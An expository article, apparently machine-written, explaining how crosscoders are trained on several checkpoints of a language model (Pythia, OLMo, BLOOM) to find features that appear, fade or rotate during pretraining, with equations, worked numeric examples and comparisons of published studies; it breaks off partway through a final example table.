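# Crosscoders and model diffing between pretraining checkpoints

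## Checkpoints, features and sparse dictionaries

A crosscoder compares the internal workings of several neural networks at once. It learns a single set of features for all of them, so researchers can follow each feature from one network to another. When the networks are copies of one language model saved at successive points in its training, researchers can see which features appear, which fade, and roughly when. This work is part of model diffing, the search for internal differences between related models. The crosscoder developed from the sparse autoencoder, which reads a single model, and both methods rely on assumptions about how networks store information.

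### Pretraining and its checkpoints

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining is the first and longest part of its training. The model predicts each next token in a text, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the actual next token a little more probable. Each adjustment is called a step. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one point in training.

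Most developers of leading models don't release their checkpoints. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) complain in *OLMo* that the most powerful models are available only through proprietary interfaces, with their training data and development undisclosed. Outside researchers therefore depend on a few published series of checkpoints, mostly from small models.

Pythia is the most widely used of them. EleutherAI, an open research group, built it for this kind of study. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) describes 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights), with 154 checkpoints for each. The first checkpoint holds the random starting weights. Ten more follow at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. All the models were trained on their data in the same order, and researchers can reconstruct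 which text was used at each step. If a feature appears between two checkpoints, they can in principle look up the text used to train the model between them.

Each Pythia step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens in total, so step 1,000 falls at about 2.1 billion tokens. Papers label checkpoints in different units. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) uses steps, while *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2026) uses tokens. The token labels are consistent with rounding each step to 2 million tokens, so the "286B" checkpoint is step 143,000, the end of the run. EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B* model card lists 299,892,736,000 tokens for that run.

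| Pythia step | Tokens, at 2,097,152 a step | Label, at 2 million a step |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 134 million | 128M |
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 1B |
| 1,000 | 2.10 billion | 2B |
| 2,000 | 4.19 billion | 4B |
| 143,000 | 299.9 billion | 286B |

The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, were trained for much longer. Groeneveld and colleagues trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on at least 2 trillion tokens each and released more than 500 checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart. Each step processes about 4 million tokens, so neighbouring checkpoints are about 4 billion tokens apart. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) dates the first OLMo models to February 2024, OLMo 2 to November 2024 and Olmo 3 to November 2025. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues released all the intermediate checkpoints of the Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters (*Olmo 3*, 2025). The base models were trained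 in three stages: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining, then 100 billion tokens weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering, and finally 50 or 100 billion tokens that include very long documents. Comparing checkpoints from different stages therefore mixes the effect of more training with the effect of different text.

The third series comes from BLOOM, a multilingual model built by hundreds of researchers and described in the BigScience Workshop's *BLOOM* (2024). The full model has 176 billion parameters, but the crosscoder work uses a version with about 1 billion, whose intermediate checkpoints are in a separate repository, BigScience's *bloom-1b1-intermediate*. Biderman and colleagues report only eight checkpoints for BLOOM, compared with 154 for Pythia. BLOOM is useful because it was trained on several languages, so researchers can test whether separate features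 for English and French verbs later merge into one.

Researchers still use older checkpoint series alongside newer ones. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses Pythia, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and two models from the LLM360 project. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 Pythia checkpoints, eleven of them from the first 512 steps. Pythia probably remains in use because it has so many early checkpoints. The smallest OLMo 2 model now has somewhat comparable early coverage. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses 37 of its checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000, or about 76 billion tokens. However, that model has no checkpoints between the random weights and step 1,000, where Pythia has ten. Checkpoint spacing limits every later result, since a feature that forms and disappears between two saved checkpoints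 can't be detected in either.

### What a model computes for a token

Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM are all transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer adds to the vector, partly by using the vectors of earlier tokens, and the model uses the result after the last layer to predict the next token. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. It has 768 numbers in Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, and 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers.

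When two checkpoints process the same sentence, each computes its own activation for the same token at the same layer. Ge and colleagues write this activation as aᶿ(x), where θ is the checkpoint and x is a particular token in a particular text. Every method for comparing the internals of checkpoints starts from these pairs of activations. Researchers usually take them from a middle layer. Bayazit and colleagues do so because earlier work found the more abstract linguistic information there, while the first and last layers stay closer to the input text and the output prediction.

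Each position in the vector, often called a neuron, seldom represents just one property of the text, such as plural nouns or French. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes the hypothesis as the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are not at right angles to each other. Under this hypothesis, most features are spread over many neurons.

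A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose a model has two neurons and must keep track of three properties. It can give each property an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two:

```
v₁ = (1, 0)     v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)     v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)
```

The first neuron now responds to all three properties, so nobody could name it from its behaviour. Each property can still be read by projecting the activation onto its vector, such as v₁ for property 1. If only property 1 is present, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which become zero if negative values are discarded. When properties 1 and 2 occur together, interference lowers both readings to 0.5. When all three occur, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero. The scheme works only if few properties are present at once, which is plausible for language because most tokens are neither French, nor in a recipe, nor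 part of a surname.

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so they have room for far more arrows. Everything that follows depends on the assumption that features are directions, which has worked well in practice.

### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few arrows out of a large stock, one can try to recover the stock from the sums. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, attempts this for one layer of one model. It is a small network with two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for each of its latents, the learned units of the dictionary. The decoder holds one vector per latent and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of those vectors. In the form that Bayazit and colleagues give:

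```
f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec
L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖W_dec,i‖
```

The first line is the encoder. It takes the dot product of the activation with each row of W_enc, one row per latent, then adds the bias b_enc, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The result f lists the strengths of all the latents, most of them zero. The second line is the decoder, in which column i of W_dec is the vector that latent i contributes and x̂ is the reconstruction. In the toy case above, an SAE with v₁, v₂ and v₃ as both its rows and its columns, and no biases, would exactly reconstruct any activation that contains a single property.

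Training adjusts the matrices and shifts to lower the loss L over many millions of activations. The loss has two competing terms. The first is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, and the second is a penalty on using latents, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more latents than the activation has dimensions could reconstruct everything by activating many latents at once, and no single latent would mean anything.

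The penalty multiplies each strength fᵢ by ‖W_dec,i‖, the length of that latent's decoder vector, called its decoder norm. Ge and colleagues point out that if the penalty applied to strengths alone, a dictionary could halve it by halving every strength and doubling every decoder vector, with no change to the reconstruction. Including the decoder norm prevents this. In a crosscoder, the norm is also used to gauge how strongly a checkpoint represents a feature.

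Other versions keep the same structure but enforce sparsity differently. Some set any latent below a learned threshold to zero, and others keep only the few strongest latents and drop the size penalty. Researchers judge all of them by how much of the variance in the activations the reconstruction explains and how many latents are active on a typical token. They can also replace x with x̂ in the model and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

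A latent is best treated as a candidate for a feature, even when the dictionary scores well. Whoever trains the dictionary chooses the number of latents, which need not match the number of features in the model. Some latents never activate after training. Others share one feature between them, or fire on several unrelated things. Labeling a latent makes the candidate specific enough to test.

### How a latent gets its label

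Training produces latents that are numbered but not named. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the model and the dictionary, record how strongly the latent activates on each token, and collect the passages where it activates most. A person or a language model then looks for what the passages share. Ge and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 for this step on a random sample of 100 latents. For each latent, they gave Claude the ten passages with the strongest activations, with 100 tokens of context and the activation strengths marked, and asked it to summarise the pattern in fewer than 20 words.

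Bayazit and colleagues labeled their crosscoder latents by hand, using the same procedure as for an SAE. In Pythia-1B, latent 1067 activates on the fragment "ans", as in "vans", latent 10523 on plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers", and latent 14623 on prepositions. Latent 3852 activates on "man", usually as a singular noun but also in the first part of "manned aircraft". They left several of the latents that mattered most for the grammar task they studied unlabeled because they could not see a pattern.

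A label obtained this way describes a latent's strongest activations. The weaker ones, which are usually far more numerous, may follow another pattern. Two annotators may also describe the same ten passages differently. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge this subjectivity and warn against reading stable, human-like concepts into latents that may not correspond to any.

### Comparing two checkpoints

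A diff shows programmers only the lines that differ between two versions of a file, so a reviewer who has already approved the old version needs to read only the changes. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced the crosscoder at Anthropic, trace the idea of doing the same for neural networks to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. The purpose was to make safety auditing easier, since someone who had examined a deployed model could concentrate on what had changed in its successor.

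A code diff compares lines, which stay the same until someone edits them. A model diff needs a similar unit. Weights are a poor choice because a single training step changes almost all of them slightly, and subtracting one checkpoint of a billion-parameter model from another gives a billion small numbers that nobody can interpret. Labelled latents look more promising. The obvious way to use them is to train an SAE on each checkpoint and compare the two lists of latents.

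Latents in two separately trained SAEs cannot be matched by number because their order is arbitrary. Reordering an SAE's latents, with each encoder row kept together with its bias and decoder column, changes neither the reconstruction nor the loss. Latent 12 may therefore respond to plural nouns in one dictionary and to line breaks in the other. The two SAEs may also split the same concept differently. For example, one may have a single latent for nouns that denote people, while the other has separate latents for singular and plural. Random starting weights can produce such differences even when the underlying model is identical. A researcher who finds a latent in the later dictionary with no counterpart in the earlier one therefore cannot immediately tell whether the model changed or only the dictionary.

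One could pair latents after the SAEs are trained, by comparing their labels or the directions of their decoder vectors. But labels are rather coarse for this, and a feature's direction may change as the model trains, which is one of the things one hopes to detect. Lindsey and colleagues expected such matching to be difficult in practice because of the randomness in SAE training.

Two other kinds of method avoid matching. A probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one named property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a model's activations. An aggregate measure, such as the average similarity between two checkpoints' activations on the same text, measures how much a whole layer or network has changed but doesn't identify what changed. A crosscoder still uses a dictionary, but does the matching during training by sharing one set of latents across all the checkpoints,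 with a separate encoder and decoder for each.

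## How a crosscoder is trained on several checkpoints

Training a crosscoder doesn't change the language model. The weights of every checkpoint stay fixed, and the optimiser adjusts only the dictionary.

### From text to a shared code

Researchers first run the same text through every checkpoint. The checkpoints of one training run share a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so their activations can be matched token by token. The choice of text limits the dictionary, since no latent can form for a feature that the text never activates. For Pythia and OLMo, Bayazit and colleagues sampled each model's own pretraining data. For BLOOM, they used a public multilingual web corpus, with BLOOM's ten most common languages in their original proportions. Ge and colleagues used SlimPajama, a broad public collection of text, for their Pythia models.

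The training data contains, for each token, one activation from each checkpoint, always at the same layer. These activations need a common scale. If one checkpoint's activations were ten times as long as another's, a 5% error in them would add a hundred times as much to the squared loss, and the dictionary would mostly fit that checkpoint. Lindsey and colleagues also used crosscoders to follow features through the layers of a single model, and there they normalised each layer separately so that each contributed comparably to the loss.

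Scale also affects how researchers interpret decoder norms. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. The chat model had larger activations, which shifted the whole distribution of relative decoder norms towards the chat model. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) centre and scale each checkpoint's vectors so that a decoder norm doesn't grow just because the vectors did. Their crosscoder takes as input the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the last layer's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It needs no text because it doesn't use activations.

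The encoders then combine the activations into one code. In the original form, the calculation for a token x is:

```
z(x)  = Σ_θ W_encᶿ aᶿ(x) + b_enc
f(x)  = ReLU(z(x))
âᶿ(x) = W_decᶿ f(x) + b_decᶿ
L(x)  = Σ_θ ‖aᶿ(x) − âᶿ(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) Σ_θ ‖W_dec,iᶿ‖
```

Here θ runs over the compared checkpoints, and aᶿ(x) is the activation at checkpoint θ. W_encᶿ is that checkpoint's encoder, a matrix with one row for each of the n latents. The first line multiplies each activation by its own encoder, sums the results, and adds the bias b_enc, which all the checkpoints share. Applying ReLU gives f(x), the strengths of the latents. In the third line, W_decᶿ is the checkpoint's decoder, b_decᶿ is its decoder bias, and âᶿ(x) is the reconstruction. The loss L adds the squared reconstruction errors of all the checkpoints to a sparsity penalty with weight λ. W_dec,iᶿ is column i of the decoder at checkpoint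 θ, and its length ‖W_dec,iᶿ‖ is the decoder norm of latent i at that checkpoint.

The strengths f(x) are the same at every checkpoint θ, while the decoder vectors can differ. If latent 12 has strength 3 on some token, the crosscoder multiplies latent 12's decoder vector at every checkpoint by 3. It therefore treats features at different checkpoints as the same when they are active on the same tokens, even if their directions differ. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method that used one dictionary for all layers and counted a feature as the same only if it kept the same direction.

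Ge and colleagues argue that reducing reconstruction error leads the crosscoder to use the same latent for the same feature at every checkpoint, even though no term in the loss rewards this directly. If latent 12 stood for plural nouns at one checkpoint and line breaks at another, every plural noun would add a spurious line-break vector to the second checkpoint's reconstruction. Using two latents for one feature would waste a latent, although they found rare cases of this among very active features.

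The penalty covers only decoder norms, so a latent can have a long decoder vector at a checkpoint whose activation contributes almost nothing to how strongly the latent fires. *fmxcoders* describes this pattern in crosscoders trained across layers, where the decoder norms were spread evenly over the layers but only one or two layers, on average, effectively drove each latent's activation. Crosscoders trained across checkpoints may behave differently, but this result is a reason to inspect the encoder as well as the decoder when a latent seems to have been present from the start.

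After each batch of tokens, the optimiser adjusts all the encoders, decoders and biases together to lower the loss. Bayazit and colleagues use 4,096 tokens per batch, or about 98,000 updates over 400 million tokens. Ge and colleagues give every checkpoint the same initial encoder and decoder, with the encoder set to the transpose of the decoder (the same numbers with rows and columns swapped). Latent 12 therefore starts out pointing the same way at all 32 checkpoints, and any later differences come from training on the checkpoints' activations.

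### One token by hand

Take an early and a late checkpoint whose activations have two dimensions, and a crosscoder with two latents. All biases are zero and λ is 0.1. For one token, suppose the values are these:

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (2, 0.2) | (1, 2) |
| Latent 1, encoder row | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| Latent 1, decoder vector | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Latent 2, encoder row | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
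| Latent 2, decoder vector | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

The encoders give each latent a strength by adding its dot products with the two activations:

```
f₁ = (0.5 × 2 + 0 × 0.2) + (0 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) = 2
f₂ = (0 × 2 + 0 × 0.2)   + (1 × 1 + 0 × 2)   = 1
```

Each decoder then rebuilds its own checkpoint from the same two strengths:

```
early: 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 0) = (2, 0)
late:  2 × (0, 1) + 1 × (1, 0) = (1, 2)
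```

The late reconstruction is exact. The early one omits the 0.2 in the second dimension, which gives a squared error of 0.04. Latent 1 has norm 1 at both checkpoints, while latent 2 has norm 0 at the early checkpoint and 1 at the late one. The penalty is therefore 0.1 × [2 × (1 + 1) + 1 × (0 + 1)] = 0.5, and the loss is 0.04 + 0.5 = 0.54.

Latent 1 is shared, although its decoder vector rotates by 90 degrees between checkpoints. Pairing latents by direction would have missed the match. Latent 2 appears to be exclusive to the late checkpoint.

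Whether latent 2 stays exclusive depends on λ. Suppose the 0.2 occurs in early activations whenever latent 2 is active and at no other time. The optimiser can then reduce the error by giving latent 2 a short early decoder vector (0, d). With everything else held fixed, the error becomes (0.2 − d)² and the penalty rises by 0.1d. The best value is d = 0.15, which lowers the loss to 0.5175. If λ were 0.4 or more, any positive d would raise the loss, so the early norm would stay at zero. Latent 2 would then look new, even though the early activation contained a trace of it.

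### Why the penalty adds up the norms

The penalty multiplies a latent's strength by the sum of its decoder norms over the checkpoints. One could instead join its decoder vectors end to end and use the length of the resulting vector, which is what an ordinary SAE would do if someone fed it all the activations as one long vector. The reconstructions would be the same. The two penalties differ in what they charge for being present at a second checkpoint:

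| Decoder norms at two checkpoints | Sum of norms | Norm of the joined vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.005 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.41 |

The middle row matters most for model diffing. With the joined norm, keeping a norm of 0.1 at the second checkpoint adds only 0.005 to the penalty, so there is almost no pressure to remove it. With the sum, it adds the full 0.1. Minder and colleagues show from the gradients that the sum pushes the smaller norm towards zero much faster, while the joined norm's pressure on it fades as it shrinks. As a result, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, summing the norms encourages exclusive latents, while a single norm over both models produces none.

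Summing the norms also makes the crosscoder's loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. If two SAEs each contained the feature with norm 1, their combined penalty would be proportional to 2, the same as the crosscoder's. With the joined norm, the penalty would be smaller for a latent spread over several checkpoints. For a latent with norm 1 at all 32 checkpoints, it would be proportional to about 5.7 instead of 32, and the crosscoder's loss would look better than the SAEs' even if the crosscoder described each checkpoint no better.

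Lindsey and colleagues say that, compared with the sum, the joined norm gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of latents active across the whole set. They consider it the better choice for anyone who needs neither exclusive latents nor a comparison with SAEs. Researchers studying checkpoints usually need exclusive latents, so they use the sum and accept that some of those latents will be false.

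### Three sparsity rules

The penalty in the equations above is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to a latent's contribution. Bayazit and colleagues use this penalty with a coefficient that rises gradually to 2 over the first 5% of training. It is simple, but it penalizes strong activations more than moderate ones, so it shrinks the activations of useful latents. Ge and colleagues add that ReLU with an L1 penalty leaves many weak activations that are mostly noise.

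BatchTopK drops the size penalty and fixes the average number of active latents per token at k. It scores each latent on each token by multiplying the latent's activation by its summed decoder norms. In a batch of N tokens, it keeps the activations with the N × k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. With k = 100 and 4,000 tokens, it keeps 400,000 activations, and one token may have 150 while another has 50. After training, a researcher may want to analyse a single sentence without a batch to rank, so Minder and colleagues replace the ranking with a fixed threshold, the lowest score kept in each training batch, averaged over batches. They also add a small auxiliary loss that trains inactive latents on the remaining error, so that fewer latents stay permanently unused.

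This rule favours shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models beats one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model, because its total is 1.2. By the same arithmetic, a latent that reduced the error by only 0.04 at each of 32 checkpoints would beat one that reduced it by 1.0 at the last checkpoint alone. Minder and colleagues tried ranking the latents separately for each model. This produced more latents that looked exclusive to the chat model, but many had counterparts that rebuilt the same feature in the base model, and the number of genuinely exclusive latents didn't rise. Using the norm of the joined vector in the score didn't help either.

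Ge and colleagues chose a third design, for which they had a reason specific to checkpoints. They use JumpReLU, which sets any latent below a learned threshold to zero, but they let the decision depend on the decoder norm at each checkpoint:

```
fᵢᶿ(x) = zᵢ(x)   if zᵢ(x) · ‖W_dec,iᶿ‖ > tᵢ
fᵢᶿ(x) = 0       otherwise
```

The value zᵢ(x) is latent i's entry in the first line of the earlier equations, before any thresholding, and is the same for all checkpoints. The latent's threshold, tᵢ, starts at 0.1. Dividing both sides by the decoder norm shows that zᵢ(x) must exceed tᵢ/‖W_dec,iᶿ‖, so the effective threshold is higher where the norm is lower. With tᵢ = 0.1, a latent whose norm is 1 at the last checkpoint is active there when zᵢ(x) exceeds 0.1. If its norm at an early checkpoint is 0.05, zᵢ(x) must exceed 2. A token with zᵢ(x) = 1 therefore activates the latent at the last checkpoint but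 not at the early one.

He and colleagues reuse this rule and explain that it includes the decoder norm because the checkpoints share one code. A threshold on the code alone would make a latent active on a given token at every checkpoint or at none. Including the norm lets a latent emerge or fade during training while keeping the same index. Ge and colleagues note that a latent that is truly inactive at a checkpoint still has a small positive decoder norm there, so readers can't identify inactive latents just by looking for norms of zero.

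An on-off rule is hard to train because a tiny change in the threshold usually changes nothing, which leaves the optimiser without a useful gradient. Ge and colleagues use straight-through estimation, which substitutes an approximate gradient, and they slow the threshold updates so that the thresholds don't rise too quickly.

Their penalty is also different. It first estimates how often each latent is active at each checkpoint, then charges for that frequency:

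```
ωᵢᶿ     = average over the batch of tanh(fᵢ(x) · ‖W_dec,iᶿ‖)
penalty = λ Σ_θ Σᵢ ωᵢᶿ (1 + ωᵢᶿ/ω₀)
```

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. It is about 0.10 for a contribution of 0.1, 0.995 for a contribution of 3, and almost exactly 1 for a contribution of 6. Raising a contribution from 3 to 6 would double its L1 penalty but barely changes its tanh penalty, so the tanh penalty does little to shrink strong activations. The average ωᵢᶿ is roughly the share of tokens on which latent i is active at checkpoint θ.

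The factor in brackets discourages latents that are active on a large share of tokens, and the constant ω₀ sets the frequency at which this begins to matter. The penalty is 1.1 times the basic rate for a latent with a frequency of one-tenth of ω₀, twice the basic rate at ω₀, and eleven times at ten times ω₀. Latents that are active on many tokens are often hard to name because they respond to many unrelated things, but some real features of text are also common, and the factor increases the penalty for representing them too.

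### Thirty-two checkpoints or three

Two studies have trained crosscoders on pretraining activations. Ge and colleagues trained one dictionary on many checkpoints, while Bayazit and colleagues trained several dictionaries on two or three checkpoints each.

| | Ge and colleagues | Bayazit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B | 1B versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM |
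| Checkpoints per crosscoder | 32 | 2 or 3 |
| Main layer | 6 of 12; 16 of 32 | 8 of 16; 12 of 24 for BLOOM |
| Crosscoder training text | 800 million tokens | 400 million tokens |
| Latents | 6,144 to 98,304 (160M); 32,768 (6.9B) | 16,384 |
| Latents per activation dimension | 8 to 128 (160M); 8 (6.9B) | 8; about 11 for BLOOM |
| Sparsity | JumpReLU with tanh and frequency penalties | ReLU with L1 penalty |

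Ge and colleagues used 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints: all 20 before step 10,000, four between steps 14,000 and 34,000, and eight between steps 47,000 and 143,000. The last eight are roughly 14,000 steps apart, or about 29 billion tokens of training. Their results therefore show early changes at the full resolution Pythia allows and late changes much more coarsely.

Bayazit and colleagues chose four checkpoints per model, guided by shifts in grammar accuracy and in the similarity of activations. For Pythia, these are at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. They trained a crosscoder on each neighbouring pair of the four and one more on the last three, and repeated every comparison with three random seeds. The step from 4 billion to 286 billion tokens covers almost 99% of Pythia's training, so a latent exclusive to the later checkpoint could have formed at any time in between.

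Neither study compares every consecutive pair of checkpoints, which for Pythia would mean 153 comparisons. Ge and colleagues come closest in early training, where neighbouring checkpoints at least share a dictionary.

The number of latents also matters. The largest dictionary of Ge and colleagues has 128 latents per activation dimension, but it is for a very small model. For the 6.9B model they have 8 per dimension, the same ratio as Bayazit and colleagues have for Pythia-1B, but their latents must cover 32 checkpoints, while those of Bayazit and colleagues cover only two or three. Covering more checkpoints can take more latents because each feature that comes and goes needs its own, although a feature that persists needs only one across all checkpoints.

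### How accurately the dictionaries rebuild each checkpoint

Ge and colleagues compared the crosscoder with SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint, using the same settings. The crosscoder explained a comparable share of the variance in each checkpoint's activations with a comparable number of active latents, even though each SAE could devote all its latents to one checkpoint. At the final checkpoint, where they varied the sparsity and compared the resulting trade-offs, the crosscoder did slightly better. They didn't tune the SAEs separately, so the best possible SAEs might do somewhat better, but by this measure a dictionary shared among 32 checkpoints evidently describes each one almost as well as a separate dictionary would.

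He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to the unembedding weights of 32 checkpoints from each of three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B. It explained 81% to 92% of the variance, nearly matching separate SAEs with far fewer active latents. It also reconstructed held-out Pythia-160M checkpoints almost as well as the ones it was trained on. Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder trained on the 18 layers of one model with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a clearly lower loss, but at large budgets it needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach a given loss.

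Explained variance treats all parts of an activation alike, even though a small part can matter a great deal to the model's predictions. Bayazit and colleagues therefore replaced the middle layer's output with its reconstruction in each checkpoint and measured the rise in cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token, so a rise means worse predictions.

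| Checkpoints compared | Latents active per token | Rise in cross-entropy, earliest to latest |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 128M, 1B | 88 | 0.00, 0.07 |
| Pythia 1B, 4B | 214 | 0.05, 0.18 |
| Pythia 4B, 286B | 190 | 0.15, 0.48 |
| Pythia 1B, 4B, 286B | 215 | 0.03, 0.16, 0.54 |
| OLMo 4B, 33B, 3,048B | 225 | 0.12, 0.18, 0.43 |
| BLOOM 6B, 55B, 341B | 118 | 0.13, 0.20, 0.22 |

Bayazit and colleagues describe these losses as mostly below 0.2 and slightly higher, about 0.35, where the checkpoints are far apart in training. Of the 27 values they report, 17 are below 0.2, but the higher values cluster at the final checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo, where the rise ranges from 0.35 to 0.54. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a rise of 0.54 means that the typical probability of the correct next token falls to about 58% of what it was.

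Their explanation is that checkpoints with less training already have a high cross-entropy, so it has less room to rise. This is plausible, because a model that predicts badly from its true activations won't do much worse from approximate ones. The figures for Pythia at 4 billion tokens also fit. Its rise is between 0.15 and 0.18 in all three crosscoders that include it, so the rise seems to depend more on the checkpoint itself than on the others in the crosscoder. But the amount of training can't be the full explanation, because BLOOM's last checkpoint has seen more tokens than Pythia's last checkpoint, and its rise is only 0.22.

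The same explanation also makes the good results at early checkpoints less convincing. Pythia at 128 million tokens barely used its activations to predict text, so the rise of 0.00 there doesn't show that the dictionary captured everything in them. Dividing each rise by the rise from deleting the layer's output would make early and late checkpoints easier to compare.

The reconstruction loses the largest amount of useful information at the final checkpoint. That is the worst place to lose it for someone looking for new features, because the final checkpoint contains whatever the model learned in the last 99% of its training. Some of the loss may come from known latents that the L1 penalty has made too weak, and some from features that have no latent at all, but the rise in cross-entropy doesn't show how much comes from each. A researcher can examine a latent that the crosscoder shows as exclusive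 to the 286B checkpoint. But if no latent appears for some ability, such as recognising a particular kind of request, the model may lack the feature, or the feature may be in the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

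## How to tell that a feature appeared, vanished or changed

A trained crosscoder has one decoder vector for each latent at each checkpoint. Researchers use these vectors to infer when a feature formed, how strong it was and whether its direction changed. The vectors are evidence only that a feature is present, meaning that the checkpoint's activations carry it. They do not show whether later layers use the feature to predict the next token. For example, a model could represent whether a noun is plural but ignore this when it picks a verb. Even a feature that the model uses may not matter for its behaviour, since other features may carry the same information and the model may write the same text without it. To show that a model uses a feature, or that the feature affects its behaviour, researchers have to run the model and usually change something inside it.

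### Norms, lifetimes and angles

The simplest measure is a feature's decoder norm at each checkpoint, plotted over training. Ge and colleagues argue that this norm shows how strongly a checkpoint represents the feature. If the checkpoint lacks the feature, a decoder vector there only adds reconstruction error and raises the sparsity penalty, so training pushes its norm towards zero. They date a feature by the checkpoint where its norm peaks, and measure how abruptly it forms by the time between when it first emerges and that peak.

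Three more readings come from the same vectors. Write d(θ) for a latent's decoder vector at checkpoint θ and n(θ) for its decoder norm:

```
relative decoder norm = n(late) / (n(early) + n(late))
lifetime              = number of checkpoints with n(θ) > 0.3
cosine                = d(early) · d(late) / (n(early) × n(late))
```

The relative decoder norm is 0 for a latent found only at the early checkpoint, 1 for one found only at the late checkpoint, and 0.5 for one equally strong at both. In one experiment, Lindsey and colleagues counted latents between 0.3 and 0.7 as stable, and they call these limits arbitrary. A latent just above 0.7 still has about 43% of its late norm at the early checkpoint, so calling it exclusive to the late checkpoint is rather strong. The limits mattered less when Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model it was fine-tuned from, because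 the latents fell into three obvious groups. Features that grow gradually over a training run may not separate as clearly.

Ge and colleagues define a latent's lifetime as the number of checkpoints where its norm is above 0.3. They set this threshold because, under their sparsity rule, even inactive latents keep norms slightly above zero. Their checkpoints are very unevenly spaced, so a latent present only from step 0 to step 512, less than 0.4% of training, has a longer lifetime (11) than one that forms at step 47,000 and lasts for the remaining two-thirds of training (8).

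Another weakness of an absolute threshold is that the loss determines only the ratios between a latent's decoder norms, not their overall size. Doubling a latent's encoder rows and bias and halving all its decoder vectors would leave the reconstruction and the penalty unchanged, yet could shorten the latent's lifetime. Ge and colleagues remove this ambiguity in their plots by rescaling each latent's curve to a maximum of 1, but their lifetime formula, as they give it, applies the threshold to the norm itself.

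A latent's norm also depends on what else is in the activation, because Ge and colleagues scale every checkpoint's activations to the same average length. They also trained a crosscoder on checkpoints of a GPT-2 model from Stanford. Early in that model's training, the vectors encoding each token's position were larger than those encoding the token itself. The position vectors made up most of the activation's length, so latents present from the start had low norms at first and peaked later. A rising norm can therefore mean that the feature has grown or that another part of the activation has shrunk.

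The cosine between a latent's vectors at the two checkpoints measures rotation. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M usually have a cosine within 0.07 of zero, so even 0.3 is well above chance. However, if one of the vectors has a norm close to zero, its direction means little.

A low cosine is harder to interpret when both norms are high. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared latents in the Sonnet comparison whose two decoder vectors had very low or negative correlation. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way, but they did not investigate this in depth. The crosscoder may also have merged two different features that fire on the same tokens. Between pretraining checkpoints, the whole set of features may also have rotated together. Comparing the angles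 between decoder vectors within each checkpoint could test for this, because a common rotation would leave those angles unchanged.

### Three latents over four checkpoints

Suppose a crosscoder covers four checkpoints, A to D, and three of its latents have these decoder norms:

| Latent | A | B | C | D | Relative norm, A to D | Lifetime | Cosine, A to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.10 |
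| Fading | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.85 |
| Rotating | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.00 |

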